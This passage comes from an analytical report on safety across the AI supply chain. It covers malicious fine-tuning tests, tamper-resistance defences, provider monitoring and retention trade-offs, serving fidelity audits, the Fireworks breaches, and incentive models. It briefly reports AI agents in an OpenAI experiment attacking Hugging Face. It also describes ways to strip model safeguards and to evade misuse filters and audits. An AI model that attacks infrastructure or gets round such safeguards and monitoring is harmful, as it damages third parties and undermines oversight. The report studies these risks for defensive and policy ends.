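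The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that OpenAI's safety advisory group reviewed the results and concluded that even the tuned model did not reach High in either field. That is a much stronger basis for a release than showing that the original model refuses bad requests, because an attacker doesn't have to use the original.

The comparison with other open models is biased, however, because Wallace and colleagues did not tune those models in the same way. They probably underestimated what an attacker could already do with them, which would make gpt-oss seem to add more risk than it did. Other limits would make the added risk seem smaller than it was. The training sets were small and the software tools around the model were simple, so a better-equipped attacker might have got more out of it.

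Comparing a new model only with existing ones also lets risk build up gradually. If each release scores 3 points above the best open model before it, no single release adds much, but ten add 30 points. Wallace and colleagues therefore say developers should consider the absolute level of risk as well as the increase.

When OpenAI trained gpt-oss, it removed some hazardous material and roughly halved several biology datasets. In the test, gpt-oss still did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a closed model with similar general ability for which OpenAI had not halved the data. This result need not contradict *Deep Ignorance*, because halving a dataset is very different from removing nearly every document that matches a list. A model can learn a fact from the copies that remain. Casper and colleagues conclude that the details of filtering matter, and complain that developers seldom publish how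 much they removed.

OpenAI's result applies to a model from August 2025. Open-weight models have since become much more capable in cybersecurity, so each new model needs its own test. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also treats malicious tuning as a necessary part of worst-case assessment. gpt-oss was the only frontier open-weight model Casper and colleagues knew of whose developer had reported such tests before release.

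### Defences that a provider can add

Safeguards in the weights are still weak against deliberate tampering. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 open-weight models, including five with extra defences against tampering, and found that the safeguards of every one failed in the worst case.

Commercial providers have more ways to preserve a model's safeguards. Hossain and colleagues explain that some defences work during tuning and others repair the model afterwards, and that both need an operator that controls the process. Someone who tunes an open model privately can leave these defences out, but a firm that tunes models for thousands of customers could apply them by default.

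*A Guardrail for Safety Preservation* (2025) proposes a defence that directs the changes made during tuning into the parts of the model that matter least for safety. The paper reports that the model kept its refusals and improved at the customer's task. It gives results for Llama 2 7B, a model from 2023, on tasks such as judging the tone of a film review, sorting news and solving school mathematics problems. A frontier model that a customer trains for weeks on complicated coding work may behave differently.

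*Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) proposes a patch that can be applied to an already tuned model without further training. The researchers tested it on 14 small models from two families. They chose mainly well-documented models from Hugging Face, so the sample may not represent what customers upload to a provider. Applying such a patch to many adapters would take little compute, but a provider would still have to check that it did not undo the tuning the customer had paid for.

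A provider can also screen the training examples, which can catch customers who don't try to hide what they are doing. Casper and colleagues call detecting disguised harmful training data an open problem, so the provider needs to test the finished model too.

Providers could also help before a release. Casper and colleagues suggest that developers widen access in stages and watch for unexpected uses before publishing the weights. Some developers give chosen inference firms a ten-day head start, which could serve as a safety trial if customers used the model during that time and the providers reported misuse to the developer. It would be too short to reveal uses that take months to develop.

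It is still unclear how well safeguards for open-weight models work outside the laboratory, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists this as a key gap in the evidence.

### What providers allow and what they enforce

Providers also set rules for customers. Stanford CRFM's *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) distinguishes these from rules for the model's behaviour, which a developer can build in through training or apply with a filter. To enforce the rules for customers, someone has to notice when a customer breaks them.

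A firm's control changes with the kind of access it offers. Thinking Machines Lab, an AI developer, for example, runs a free research service that only answers requests and a tuning service called Tinker, and has published the weights of some models.

Thinking Machines Lab's *tml free research api tier terms of service* bar users of the research service from tuning the model or obtaining its weights. The company may review prompts and answers, by hand or automatically, and all use passes through its own machines.

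Tinker customers can tune models and, for certain open ones, download the result. Thinking Machines Lab's *Service Terms of Use* (2026) bans illegal, fraudulent and harmful uses, and makes customers responsible for their own training data. Customers must give accurate account details and confirm that they are not on a sanctions list. The company has "the right (but not the obligation)" to monitor customers, and it can suspend an account immediately if it finds a security risk or a breach of its rules. Customers who leave in good standing normally have 30 days to collect their data and weights, but the terms don't promise this to customers expelled for a breach. Customers who have already downloaded their model can keep running it elsewhere after losing access to Tinker.

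Thinking Machines Lab relies on a licence condition for its published weights. Its *Model Acceptable Use Policy* (2026) has the most detailed of the three lists of banned uses. It bans, among other things, weapons capable of mass casualties, attacks on infrastructure and sexual material involving children. The policy also forbids users to remove safeguards for any of the banned purposes, and makes companies that build products on the model answerable for their users. Thinking Machines can act on breaches it hears about, but it has no logs of private use to search for them.

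Google keeps more control over its closed models. According to *Abuse monitoring*, Google stores prompts, added context and outputs from the Gemini API for 55 days to detect violations, and authorised employees may review what its automated systems flag. Google says it uses these logs only to enforce its policy, not for training.

Together's terms allow it to close an account immediately and without notice for a prohibited use, according to *Prohibited Uses and Content Restrictions*, ConductAtlas' automated summary of those terms.

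None of these documents shows how often a company checks for misuse or what it does when it finds some. A company with the right to monitor may have a team that reviews alerts every day, or it may never have used that right. Large customers may also have different rules, since Thinking Machines lets a separate enterprise agreement override its standard terms. Outsiders would learn much more from regular figures on alerts reviewed, accounts closed and tuned models rejected than from another list of banned uses.

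Casper and colleagues report that model hubs such as Hugging Face can struggle to find and remove models that break their content rules, because there are so many to check. They also report that people have tuned thousands of open text models specifically to disable safeguards. Some of the Hugging Face models in *Safety Direction Adapter* were unsafe by design. Researchers need such models to test defences, so their presence on Hugging Face alone does not prove that it failed to enforce a rule.

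### Keeping no data and detecting misuse

Many customers do not want a provider to keep their prompts, which may contain patients' records or unpublished code. Together offers a mode in which it stores neither prompts nor outputs, according to ConductAtlas' *Zero Data Retention Mode*, a summary that a language model wrote and no person has read. Together reportedly says it cannot retrieve this data afterwards. If a victim traced an attack to an account using this mode, Together would have no prompts to examine.

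A provider can still screen each request as it arrives and then delete it. But harmful requests are rare, so even an accurate filter can flag mostly harmless ones. Suppose a provider handles 10 million requests a day, 100 of them harmful, and its filter catches 90% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. It will raise 90 correct alerts and about 10,000 false ones, so fewer than one alert in a hundred is correct. Blocking every flagged request would annoy thousands of honest users a day. Having a person check them first would mean keeping the text at least until the check is done.

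One compromise is to store only flagged requests. In this example the provider could delete 99.9% of the traffic immediately and still have the flagged requests to investigate. It would lose the ten harmful requests that the filter missed, along with any plan that a user had split into innocent-looking questions. Finding those requires a longer record, such as Google's 55 days. Thinking Machines sets no fixed period for Tinker and keeps customers' content only as needed to provide the service and comply with the law.

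Another compromise is to delete the text but count each customer's alerts. A customer that sends 1,000 harmless requests a month can expect one false alert. If it also sends 20 harmful requests, it can expect about 19 alerts in all, which is easy to notice. But counting works badly for the application companies that make up much of the industry's business. A company that passes on a million requests a month from its users will set off about 1,000 false alerts. That count will vary by around 30 from month to month by chance, so 18 real alerts from one dangerous user would go unnoticed.

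The provider could solve this by asking the application company to send an anonymous code for each user. The provider could then count alerts by user without knowing who anyone is, but the application company would have to look up the person behind a suspicious code and take action. If the company kept no record of which code belonged to which user, neither firm could find the person responsible.

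## Whether the served model is faithful and secure

A developer usually tests a model's safety on its own machines, with its own settings. Customers then buy the model from providers that may run it differently. In *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026), Li, He and colleagues separate the model from the service that a customer uses, which they define by eight items:

service = (v, p, π, W, C, L, R, t)

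Here v is the model version, p the provider, π the request format, W the provider's context-length policy, C the prices, L the speed, R the reliability and t the time of measurement. Providers also differ in numerical precision and in the safety filters they put around the model. Safety test results for one provider's service may therefore not hold for another provider, or for the same provider a month later.

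### How the same weights can give different answers

Many providers store weights at lower precision, and the rounding slightly changes the probability of each token. This matters most when two responses are almost equally likely. Suppose a model has a 52% chance of starting its answer with a refusal and a 48% chance of complying. If the provider always picks the likelier option, the model refuses every time. But the log-odds of refusal, ln(0.52 ÷ 0.48), are only 0.08, so a rounding error that lowered them by 0.1 would make the model comply every time. The same error would hardly affect a request that the model refuses with 99% probability, where the log-odds are 4.6, so a test made up of blatantly harmful requests could miss the change. Rounding can also make a model refuse more often.

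A chat model learns from conversations in a fixed layout, called a chat template, with markers that separate the application's instructions, the user's messages and the model's replies. The provider's software has to reproduce that layout. If it leaves out a marker or puts the instructions in the wrong place, the text will differ from the conversations in which the model learned to refuse harmful requests, and the model may refuse them less reliably.

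Providers also set their own limits on the length of a conversation. Suppose a model's developer allows 128,000 tokens of context but the provider allows only 32,000, and an application puts its instructions, including its safety rules, at the start of every conversation. The customer will notice if the provider rejects longer conversations. But if the provider drops the oldest text to make room, it removes the safety rules first, and tests with short prompts won't reveal the problem.

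A limit on answer length can distort a test of a served model. *You Cannot Pick a Provider from the Price List* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an early run in which the limit was too low. It cut off a strong model's reasoning and made the model look badly degraded. In a safety test, the same mistake could make a model look safer than it is, because a harmful answer cut off after its introduction may count as harmless.

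Faults in the serving software can breach confidentiality as well as reduce quality. On 23 September 2025 Google discovered that its Vertex AI service had sent a limited number of responses to the wrong recipients, according to Google Cloud's *Security bulletins* (2025). The fault, which Google has fixed, affected certain third-party models when customers received answers piece by piece, but not Google's own Gemini models. Testing the models' weights could not have found it, because it was in the software that served them.

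### Price, speed and accuracy

He and colleagues measured how much providers of the same model differ. They tested six open models from DeepSeek, Google, Meta and Mistral, sending all requests through one aggregator. They fixed each request to a single provider and switched off automatic rerouting. The main comparison used short tests of mathematics, extracting information from text and classifying sentiment. This gave 18 combinations of model and task, each with 4 to 11 providers. They repeated the measurements 13 and 43 days after the first round.

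Within one combination, the dearest provider charged up to 8.8 times as much as the cheapest, and the slowest took up to 68 times as long as the fastest. To decide which providers were good enough, He and colleagues set a quality floor for each combination:

floor = best provider's score − 5 percentage points

The cheapest provider fell below the floor in 5 of the 18 combinations, and the dearest in 3.

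The floor is relative to the best score, so every provider could pass even if they all ran damaged copies of a model. A provider can also fail by bad luck, because the best of several scores is often partly lucky and the short tests had few questions. Extraction scores of 80, 93 and 100% would fit a 15-question test, in which one wrong answer puts a provider below a floor of 95%. He and colleagues accept that these tests can show large differences but not differences of a few points.

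So they also ran three larger public tests, with 150 mathematics problems, 150 knowledge questions and 100 programming tasks. The clearest failure was Cloudflare's copy of Llama 3.3 70B, which cost six times as much as DeepInfra's.

| Llama 3.3 70B | Price per million tokens | Mathematics | Knowledge | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepInfra | $0.21 | 96% | 81% | 84% |
| Cloudflare | $1.27 | 56% | 78% | 63% |

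The 40-point difference in mathematics is about nine times its standard error, so chance cannot explain it. He et al. did not investigate the cause, which could be rounding, a software fault, the provider's settings or the way the aggregator passed on the requests.

Only Cloudflare's copy of Llama clearly differed from the others, in 2 of the 18 combinations of model and large test. That does not prove that the other providers were equally good. He et al. could confirm statistically that the cheapest provider was within 5 points of the best in only 4 of 17 combinations. With 150 questions and scores near 80%, the difference between two providers has a standard error of about 4.6 points, almost as large as that 5-point margin.

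More expensive providers were consistently faster but generally no more accurate, so a customer cannot avoid a degraded copy by paying more. He and colleagues calculated rank correlations, which run from −1 to 1, for 21 combinations of ten models and the large tests. The correlation between price and waiting time was negative in all 21 combinations, with a median of −0.61. The median correlation between price and accuracy was +0.05, and it fell to −0.22 when they used the earliest run instead of the latest.

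Choosing the cheapest provider that met the floor and answered at least 90% of requests saved a median of 50% compared with the most expensive provider. He and colleagues also give a median of 56.5%, but that figure does not match their main table. The table lists a saving of zero for Llama 3.1 8B on mathematics, while an appendix lists 84%. Even the 50% overstates what most customers would save, because few would otherwise choose the most expensive provider. The cheapest acceptable provider was also typically 7.8 times as slow as the fastest acceptable one, measured by the wait that 95% of requests stayed within.

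The best choice changed in 4 of 17 combinations during the first 13 days and in 2 of 18 during the next 30. Most changes happened because providers became available, limited requests or left the market. But in one case DeepInfra's accuracy fell below the floor on the same Llama model on which it did well in the larger tests.

Using one aggregator from one location also limits the results. The measured waiting times include delays caused by the aggregator and by the distance to each provider, and rapid testing can trigger rate limits that make a provider look unavailable. The aggregator showed a constant price for one developer that publishes higher rates for peak hours. When He and colleagues sent matched batches of work directly to that developer, it charged them substantially more at peak times.

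### What accuracy tests can miss about refusals

The tests by He and colleagues did not cover refusals, so they cannot show which providers are safer. They do show that damage to one ability can leave another almost intact. A customer that tested Cloudflare's Llama only on knowledge questions would have found it nearly normal. A copy that answers ordinary questions well could still refuse harmful requests less reliably, just as a tuned model can improve at its job while harmful behaviour returns.

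Accuracy alone is a poor guide to how a served copy of a model affects overall risk. A copy that reasons badly may refuse less often but also give an attacker less useful help. One provider's filters may block requests that the model would answer, making the service safer than the weights alone, while another provider may run the same weights without a filter. Customers choosing between providers need to test each complete service with their own application's instructions in place.

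Collecting a thousand answers from each of the eighteen sellers of DeepSeek V4 Pro would cost about $9, or about 50 cents per seller. That excludes scoring the answers, which is harder. The prompts should include harmless requests that resemble dangerous ones, because otherwise a service that refuses everything would get the best score.

### Checking what a provider runs

Developers can help by publishing conformance tests, which are fixed sets of prompts, settings and checks for providers that host their models. Moonshot AI has one for its Kimi models. A provider or customer runs the test on the hosted service and compares the results with the developer's own. The developer is well placed to write the test because it knows the correct chat template and settings. If it gives some providers the weights before release, it could require them to pass the test before offering the model. But a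 conformance test covers only what the developer puts in it, so one that checks only accuracy and formatting would not detect a change in the model's refusals.

A customer can also test statistically whether two services run the same model. The test needs a trusted copy for comparison, which anyone with enough hardware can make by running the published weights as the developer recommends. For a closed model, the customer has to rely on the developer's own service for the comparison.

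The simplest version is to ask both copies the same question many times. Suppose the trusted copy answers "yes" 70% of the time and the provider's copy 60%. With 1,000 answers from each, the 10-point difference is more than four times its standard error of 2.1 points, so the two almost certainly differ.

For longer answers, the tester needs a measure of how much two texts differ, *d*, such as the number of positions at which their characters do not match. If X and X′ are separate answers from the trusted copy, and Y and Y′ are separate answers from the provider, the tester calculates

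difference = 2 × average *d*(X, Y) − average *d*(X, X′) − average *d*(Y, Y′)

If both services produce answers with the same probabilities, the measured difference between them should be close to zero. To see whether a larger difference could be due to chance, the tester mixes all the answers, splits them at random into two groups and recalculates the difference, repeating this many times with new splits. If fewer than one random split in a hundred gives a difference as large as the real one, the services probably differ.

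A provider that saves money with speculative decoding would pass this kind of test if it used the exact acceptance rule, but could fail if it used a laxer one. Failing does not show that the provider's answers are worse or less safe. With enough samples, the test would detect small rounding differences between two honest services, so the tester has to decide beforehand how much difference is acceptable.

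Both methods also depend on the provider treating test prompts like any others. A provider that recognised a public test could send it to a better copy of the model. An auditor can make this harder by using unpublished prompts, sending them through ordinary customer accounts and varying the timing. The auditor could also inspect the weights and settings on the provider's servers, if the provider consents.

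One audit cannot show how a provider will behave later. A simulation by He et al. used recorded answers from providers of Llama 3.3 70B and made a cheap provider much worse partway through. A customer that retested every provider every 400 requests still sent 17.3% of its requests to a provider below the quality floor. When the customer also monitored the accuracy of ordinary answers between tests, the share fell to 0.45%.

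A fuller system, FACET, then ran on live services for 36 hours. It began with a trusted provider at $1.04 per million tokens, tested cheaper ones on each kind of task, and moved traffic only to those that passed. It handled 538 requests and sent 130 test questions, which cost about one cent. Most traffic moved to a provider charging $0.21, and total cost, including the tests, fell by 57%. No provider's quality collapsed during the trial, so the trial did not show whether FACET would detect a collapse.

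Monitoring works only if someone can score the answers correctly. In another simulation, the evaluator wrongly accepted 90% of a bad provider's mistakes, and the customer sent 73% of its requests to that provider. The share fell to 0.4% when the customer scored the tests against known correct answers and independently checked 5% of the answers to ordinary requests. Scoring is easier for mathematics than for safety, because people may disagree about whether an answer to a borderline request is harmful. A customer monitoring refusals would probably need people to review a sample.

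### The two breaches at Fireworks

A provider that runs a model faithfully can still lose its customers' data. Fireworks detected a breach on 6 October 2026. The company first said that an outsider had used internal credentials to reach the settings of evaluation jobs in a limited number of accounts, according to Infobae's *Una ola de ciberataques afecta a plataformas de inteligencia artificial* (2026). Such settings often contain passwords and access keys. Fireworks said at the time that it had found no evidence of access to models, training data or customers' requests.

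Fireworks' account had changed a good deal by 9 November. Investigators from Palo Alto Networks attributed the first attack to a well-known criminal group that steals for money, as Greig (2026) reports in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*. Fireworks also disclosed that intruders had breached it a second time on 24 October, reaching its development machines through the outside cloud company that hosted them. Together, the breaches exposed billing records, datasets and the weights of some customers' models, according to Cybernews' *Uber confirms data breach exposing thousands of drivers’ personal information*. UNN's *Nvidia-backed startup Fireworks AI hacked for the second time in several weeks*, citing Bloomberg, reports that the second breach reached tens of thousands of files and that nobody had yet identified the intruders.

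Notion used Fireworks to run open models and to sort users' AI chats for Insights, a feature that shows companies how their staff use AI. Fireworks told Notion about the unauthorised access on 2 November, and Notion at first believed that it involved only artificial test data, according to UA.News' *Notion Confirms Leak of User Correspondence Due to Fireworks AI Hack*. Notion disconnected from Fireworks the next morning and deleted its files there. Fireworks did not warn until 6 November, 13 days after the second breach, that the intruders might have taken real customer records.

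*Notion Customer Data Compromised in Fireworks AI Hack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that the stolen chats came from fewer than 1% of Notion's workspaces and that most contained nothing linking them to a particular account. They still contained everything users had typed, which could include passwords. Notion has suspended Insights and stopped using Fireworks to serve models.

Uber learned of the first breach on 9 October and also cut its data connections. Cybernews reports that Uber's notices in Massachusetts, South Carolina and Rhode Island cover 7,870 people whose driving licence details the intruders took. The Russian business outlet Инк reports that Uber is notifying nearly 150,000 drivers.

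The breach spread furthest at Cursor, which had given Fireworks a key to storage that the two companies shared. An intruder used the key to copy records of coding sessions, mostly from 2025, according to Network Security Magazine's *Cursor Says Stolen Fireworks AI Key Led to Trojanized Claude Code Extension*. According to TecnoAndroid's *Cursor violato*, the records came from customers who had not turned on Cursor's Privacy Mode, so Cursor could use their data for training. Some records contained credentials for other Cursor systems.

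On 29 October the intruder used a stolen credential to put a tampered version of Anthropic's Claude Code extension on Cursor's marketplace. It stayed there for about 11 hours and affected up to 5,000 users, according to CNA's *Cursor says up to 5,000 users affected by tampered Claude Code extension*. The extension tried to give the intruder remote access to users' computers, although Cursor said a key step would have failed on most of them. Cursor found no effect on its production systems or customers' code repositories. It rebuilt the marketplace, replaced the exposed credentials and moved its inference traffic away from Fireworks.

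Fireworks replaced credentials, removed unnecessary privileges and improved its monitoring. These measures address access to its systems, but the harm also depended on how much data its customers had stored or shared there. If Cursor had deleted session records after 90 days, those from 2025 would no longer have been in the shared storage in October 2026. Limiting stored data is harder for firms that tune models than for firms that only serve them, because they need to keep a customer's examples at least until training ends.

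### Stolen access to models

Fireworks was one of many targets. According to Infobae, the Google-owned security company Wiz counted at least 14 platforms for building and hosting AI applications that had reported incidents between October and early November. Wiz found no flaw common to the incidents and too little evidence to attribute them all to a single group.

In several cases the thieves wanted keys to AI models, which they could use or resell while the victim paid. Researchers at Google and Mandiant found one resale service that charges about $60 a month for access that would legitimately cost $100 to $250, and some victims' bills reached $1 million (Help Net Security, *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills*, 2026). At Railway, a hosting platform, an intruder obtained stored settings from up to 100,000 workspaces, and thieves ran up an estimated $740,000 in charges on the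 stolen keys (iTnews, *App hoster Railway attackers ran up US$740,000 on stolen AI keys*).

This trade also weakens safeguards against misuse. A person who buys stolen access sends requests in the victim's name, so the provider's identity checks identify the victim instead of the buyer. If the provider closes the account, the victim loses access and the buyer moves on to another stolen key. Railway suspects that the thieves resold its customers' keys for distillation, which would also help buyers get around a developer's ban on copying its models. Railway also believes that the intruder used models with their refusals removed, but it has not published the evidence.

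### A few large suppliers or many small ones

Concentrating customers at a few providers can make a breach less likely for each company but more dangerous for the economy as a whole, because one breach can expose many companies at once. Suppose a thousand companies share one provider that has a 2% chance of a serious breach each year. On average, 20 companies a year are exposed, but the number is zero in most years and could be a thousand in a bad one. If each company instead runs its own servers, with an independent 5% chance of a breach, the average rises to 50, but the number will nearly always be between 36 and 64.

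The real difference is less extreme. Fireworks has more than 10,000 customers, and it says the first breach affected only a limited number of them. Good separation between accounts can keep one intrusion from exposing every customer. But a large provider holds more keys and data, which attracts more capable attackers, so its chance of a breach may rise as it grows.

Small operators often have less money to prevent a breach or recover from one. Fireworks could hire specialist investigators, but Zeabur, another platform on Wiz's list, announced that it would close because of its incident. A company that hosts a model itself keeps its data away from shared providers but has to secure its own server. The Google and Mandiant researchers found that thieves look for models left open to the internet.

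Using two providers protects a customer from an interruption at either one, but can increase the risk of data theft. If both hold the same data and each has an independent 2% chance of a breach, the chance of at least one breach is almost 4%. The customer can avoid that extra risk and keep most of the benefit by setting up the second provider in advance but sending it no private data until the first one fails.

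Model hubs are another shared point of failure, and AI agents in an OpenAI experiment attacked one of them, Hugging Face, in July 2026. An intruder who could alter a popular model's files could harm every provider that downloaded them. Providers can reduce this danger by recording a cryptographic fingerprint of each file, a short code that changes if any part of the file does, and comparing it with one that the developer publishes outside the hub. A private mirror also helps if the provider copied the files before anyone altered them.

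Theft of weights does the most harm when the provider holds a closed model. Thieves who copy a published model gain only what they could have downloaded. A customer's tuned version may reveal private methods or data, but its general abilities come mostly from the public base. Thieves who copied a strong closed model would gain a capability that its developer had chosen not to release, and the provider could not filter or log their use of it, or stop them by closing an account. Services such as Baseten's Frontier Gateway, which host closed models for smaller developers, therefore need to protect those weights more strongly than the open models they also serve.

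## Who has the incentive and the legal duty to keep deployment safe

Safety work by one firm in the AI supply chain often benefits the others, and the firm that pays for it may get little of the gain. By the earlier estimate, filtering dangerous texts out of a large training set might cost a developer about $280,000. If the filter saves $10,000 for each of a hundred companies that host or tune the model, it is worth $1 million to them together. But no single company would pay $280,000 to save $10,000, and a developer that gives its weights away can't recover the cost through fees.

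Sharing revenue creates a similar problem. Suppose a legal software company pays half its revenue to the developer of its model. More testing would cost the software company $100,000 and bring in $150,000 of sales. The two firms together would gain $50,000, but the software company would keep only $75,000 of the sales and lose $25,000 overall, so it doesn't do the testing.

Four papers analyse such chains with formal models. They disagree about whether a weak safety rule can make matters worse.

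### Sharing the work and the revenue

Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2023), in *Fine-Tuning Games*, study a developer that builds a general model and a specialist that adapts it. The two firms first bargain over how to divide the revenue. The developer then brings the model to some level of performance, and the specialist decides how much to add. In the simplest version, revenue equals the final performance, and each firm's cost rises with the square of its own contribution. If the developer's share of revenue is δ, and the cost coefficients are c₀ for the developer and c₁ for the specialist, their best choices are:

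developer's contribution = δ ÷ (2c₀)

specialist's contribution = (1 − δ) ÷ (2c₁)

Each firm pays the whole cost of its own work but keeps only part of the revenue, so both do less than would maximise their joint profit.

A developer that could dictate the revenue split might still leave the specialist a share, because a share gives the specialist a reason to improve the product. If the specialist's cost coefficient is half the developer's, the developer earns the most by keeping two thirds of the revenue, and its profit is a third higher than if it kept everything.

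When there are many specialists, Laufer and colleagues expect three kinds of behaviour: contributors improve the model, free-riders sell it unchanged, and abstainers don't use it. They predict what a specialist will do from whether its share of revenue would cover its costs if it added nothing, and whether a little work would then add more revenue than cost. If both are true, it contributes; if only the first is true, it free-rides; if neither is true, it abstains. An inference provider that sells an open model unchanged is a free-rider in this sense, though it may work hard on speed and price.

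### How a weak rule can lower safety

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) applies the same sequence to safety. A regulator first sets a minimum level of safety for the developer, the specialist or both. Customers pay more for a safer product, so the firms do some safety work even without a rule.

Suppose all the cost and revenue coefficients are 1 and the firms split the revenue equally. Without a rule, the developer brings safety to 0.25 and the specialist adds another 0.25. Each firm earns 0.5 × 0.50 − 0.25² = 0.1875.

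Now the regulator requires the specialist to reach a safety level of 0.49, slightly less than the firms already achieve. The developer can stop its safety work, because the specialist must meet the requirement before it can sell anything. The developer earns 0.5 × 0.49 = 0.245 and spends nothing. The specialist earns 0.245 − 0.49² = 0.005, just enough to stay in business. Final safety falls from 0.50 to 0.49.

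| Rule | Developer's safety work | Final safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Specialist must reach 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| Specialist must reach 1 | 0.29 | 1.00 | 0.41 | 0 |
| Developer must reach 0.5 and specialist 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

A weaker rule can reduce safety more than a stricter one. With these numbers, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.50 leads the developer to stop, and a minimum at the bottom of that range cuts final safety by a quarter. A minimum below 0.375 has no effect.

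The firms might choose a different split once they know the rule. If they pick the split that maximises their joint profit under the 0.49 rule, final safety is still 0.49, but the developer takes 88% of the revenue and does half the work, and the specialist's profit falls to zero.

A strict rule for the specialist alone raises safety, but the developer takes all the profit. Regulating both firms produces the same safety and leaves both better off than having no rule. Without a regulator, the firms couldn't rely on an agreement to do this much safety work, because the specialist moves last and would gain by doing less than it had promised. A legal minimum makes the promise credible, which may be one reason some companies ask for regulation.

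Laufer and colleagues prove that, when costs are quadratic and both firms receive part of the revenue, at least one weak rule for the specialist backfires. The range of rules that backfire is wider when the developer's share is larger. Rules also backfired in their simulations in which the firms chose performance and safety together.

### When firms make up the difference themselves

Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, finds no backfiring. In Tsoy's model, one developer sells access to several firms that compete for the same consumers. The developer pays for some safety training and then bargains with each firm over its fee. The firms add safety training of their own and decide how much to sell. Accidents cost them money through fines or lost reputation, and more safety data reduces that cost:

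cost per unit sold = *a* + *b* ÷ (*k* + *n*^ρ)^β

Here *k* is the firm's own safety data and *n* is the developer's. The exponent ρ is between 0 and 1 because the developer's general data suits the firm's task less well than the firm's own data. The term *a* covers costs that safety training cannot remove, *b* sets the size of those it can reduce, and β sets how quickly they fall.

Each firm has a target for total safety and adds to the developer's work until it reaches that target. Suppose the target is 10 and ρ is 0.5. If the developer supplies 6.25 units of data, they count as 2.5 toward each firm's target, so each firm adds 7.5. If the developer supplies only 4 units, they count as 2, so each firm adds 8.

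This is why a weak rule does no harm in Tsoy's model. Without a rule, the specialist in Laufer and colleagues' example adds 0.25 whatever the developer has done, so a developer that does less has a less safe product and less revenue. The rule protects the developer from that loss by forcing the specialist to make up the difference. Tsoy's firms make up the difference anyway, so a minimum below their target gives the developer nothing new to exploit. A minimum above the target raises safety, though a very strict one could lead firms not to use the model at all. Tsoy attributes the different result to the earlier paper's simplified costs and lack of direct competition between specialists.

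The developer may still do too little safety work. Suppose it serves ten firms, charges each a flat subscription, has half the bargaining power and pays the same as they do for a unit of data. With the same target and ρ as before, it supplies 6.25 units, although 25 would be best for the group. Final safety is 10 in both cases, but the group spends about 80 instead of 74 because each of the ten firms repeats work that the developer could have done once.

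Competition, however, generally leads firms to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's combined profit, because a safer firm has lower costs and takes customers from its rivals.

Tsoy also finds that moving part of an existing liability for accidents from the firms to the developer doesn't change anyone's safety work, because the developer recovers the money through higher fees. The developer of a free open-weight model charges no fee, so it couldn't pass on its liability this way and might spend more on safety or stop publishing weights.

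Tsoy argues that open-weight models don't change how much anyone invests in safety. A firm that could switch to an open model if negotiations fail can bargain for a lower fee, but the lower fee doesn't change the value of one more safety example to either side.

That applies to firms that keep buying the closed model. A firm that switches to the open model loses the closed developer's safety training. In the example, it would do the missing work itself and return to its target of 10. But if the developer had supplied 144 units, worth 12 to each firm, the switch would reduce total safety from 12 to 10. Tsoy assumes that the open model has had only basic safety training, which isn't true of gpt-oss, for example.

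### Competition between firms that tune

*The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (Qian, Mehra and Liu, 2025) studies one developer and two competing firms that fine-tune its model. The developer sets separate prices for fine-tuning and inference. The firms choose how much data to prepare, which determines the quality of their products, and then set their own prices. The costs of preparing data and of fine-tuning both rise with the square of the amount of data.

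Stronger price competition can reduce quality, because a firm with a smaller margin earns less from improving its product. Suppose the developer's services are free, preparing data has a cost coefficient of 1, and customers do not compare the two firms' quality. Each firm then adds 0.33 to the base model's quality if customers also ignore the difference in price, but only 0.22 if they respond to that difference as strongly as to the price itself.

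In the full model, the developer also adjusts its prices. Qian and colleagues find that stronger price competition then helps consumers only if tuning or data preparation is expensive. Government subsidies for computing are worth their cost only if tuning and data preparation are both fairly cheap. Stronger quality competition always helps consumers, but it reduces the tuning firms' profits and raises the developer's.

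Their measure is consumer surplus, meaning what customers would have been willing to pay minus what they did pay. It includes safety only if customers notice and value it. A policy that made safety test results public could lead firms to compete on safety. Without public results, price competition could lead a firm to cut its safety testing first, since few customers would notice.

### Which assumptions fit real firms

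None of the four models includes a separate inference provider. Qian and colleagues assume that the developer keeps the weights and does both the tuning and the serving, which fits a closed developer's own tuning service. But Fireworks sells tuning and serving for models that other companies trained, so the firm that sees the customer's data did not do the original safety training.

Revenue sharing is also rarer than Laufer and colleagues assume. A developer that publishes weights for free gets no share of a host's sales, so those sales give it no incentive for safety that a weak rule could remove. Their model fits better when an inference firm shares revenue with a developer in return for early access. If the developer's share is 20% and the example's other numbers stay the same, only minimums between 0.45 and 0.50 backfire, and they reduce safety by at most a tenth.

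A more serious problem is that in both of the theoretical models that cover safety, it can only rise along the chain from developer to specialist. In practice, fine-tuning can destroy the developer's safety work, as it did with UltraMedical's version of Llama in one test. The specialist had probably spent nothing on safety, and its tuning made the product less safe than the original model.

Tsoy also assumes that firms know how safe the developer's model is and exactly how much safety to add. A company that doesn't test a tuned model's safety can't correct a shortfall it hasn't found. A required safety test could help such companies by revealing the shortfall, even if the required score were low.

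The incentives in these models come from customers, fines and reputation. If someone uses a hosted AI model to attack a hospital, most of the harm falls on people who never bought anything from the host, so a company may have little commercial reason to prevent such harm unless the law gives it one. Tsoy explicitly leaves out catastrophic risks.

### When a tuner takes on a developer's duties in the EU

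The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. It exempts many open-weight models from some of the documentation. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a systemic risk, and its developer must also assess and reduce that risk and report serious incidents.

A company that changes someone else's model can take on these duties. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 set the usual threshold for the computing used in the changes at one third of that used to train the original. For an ordinary model, the company then has duties only for its own changes, such as documenting the data it added. The guidelines are the Commission's interpretation of the Act, and the EU's courts could interpret it differently.

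Few customers of inference firms come anywhere near that threshold. DeepSeek-V3 took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations to train, so one third is 1.1 × 10²⁴. The model uses 37 billion weights for each token. At six operations per weight per token, tuning it on a billion tokens takes

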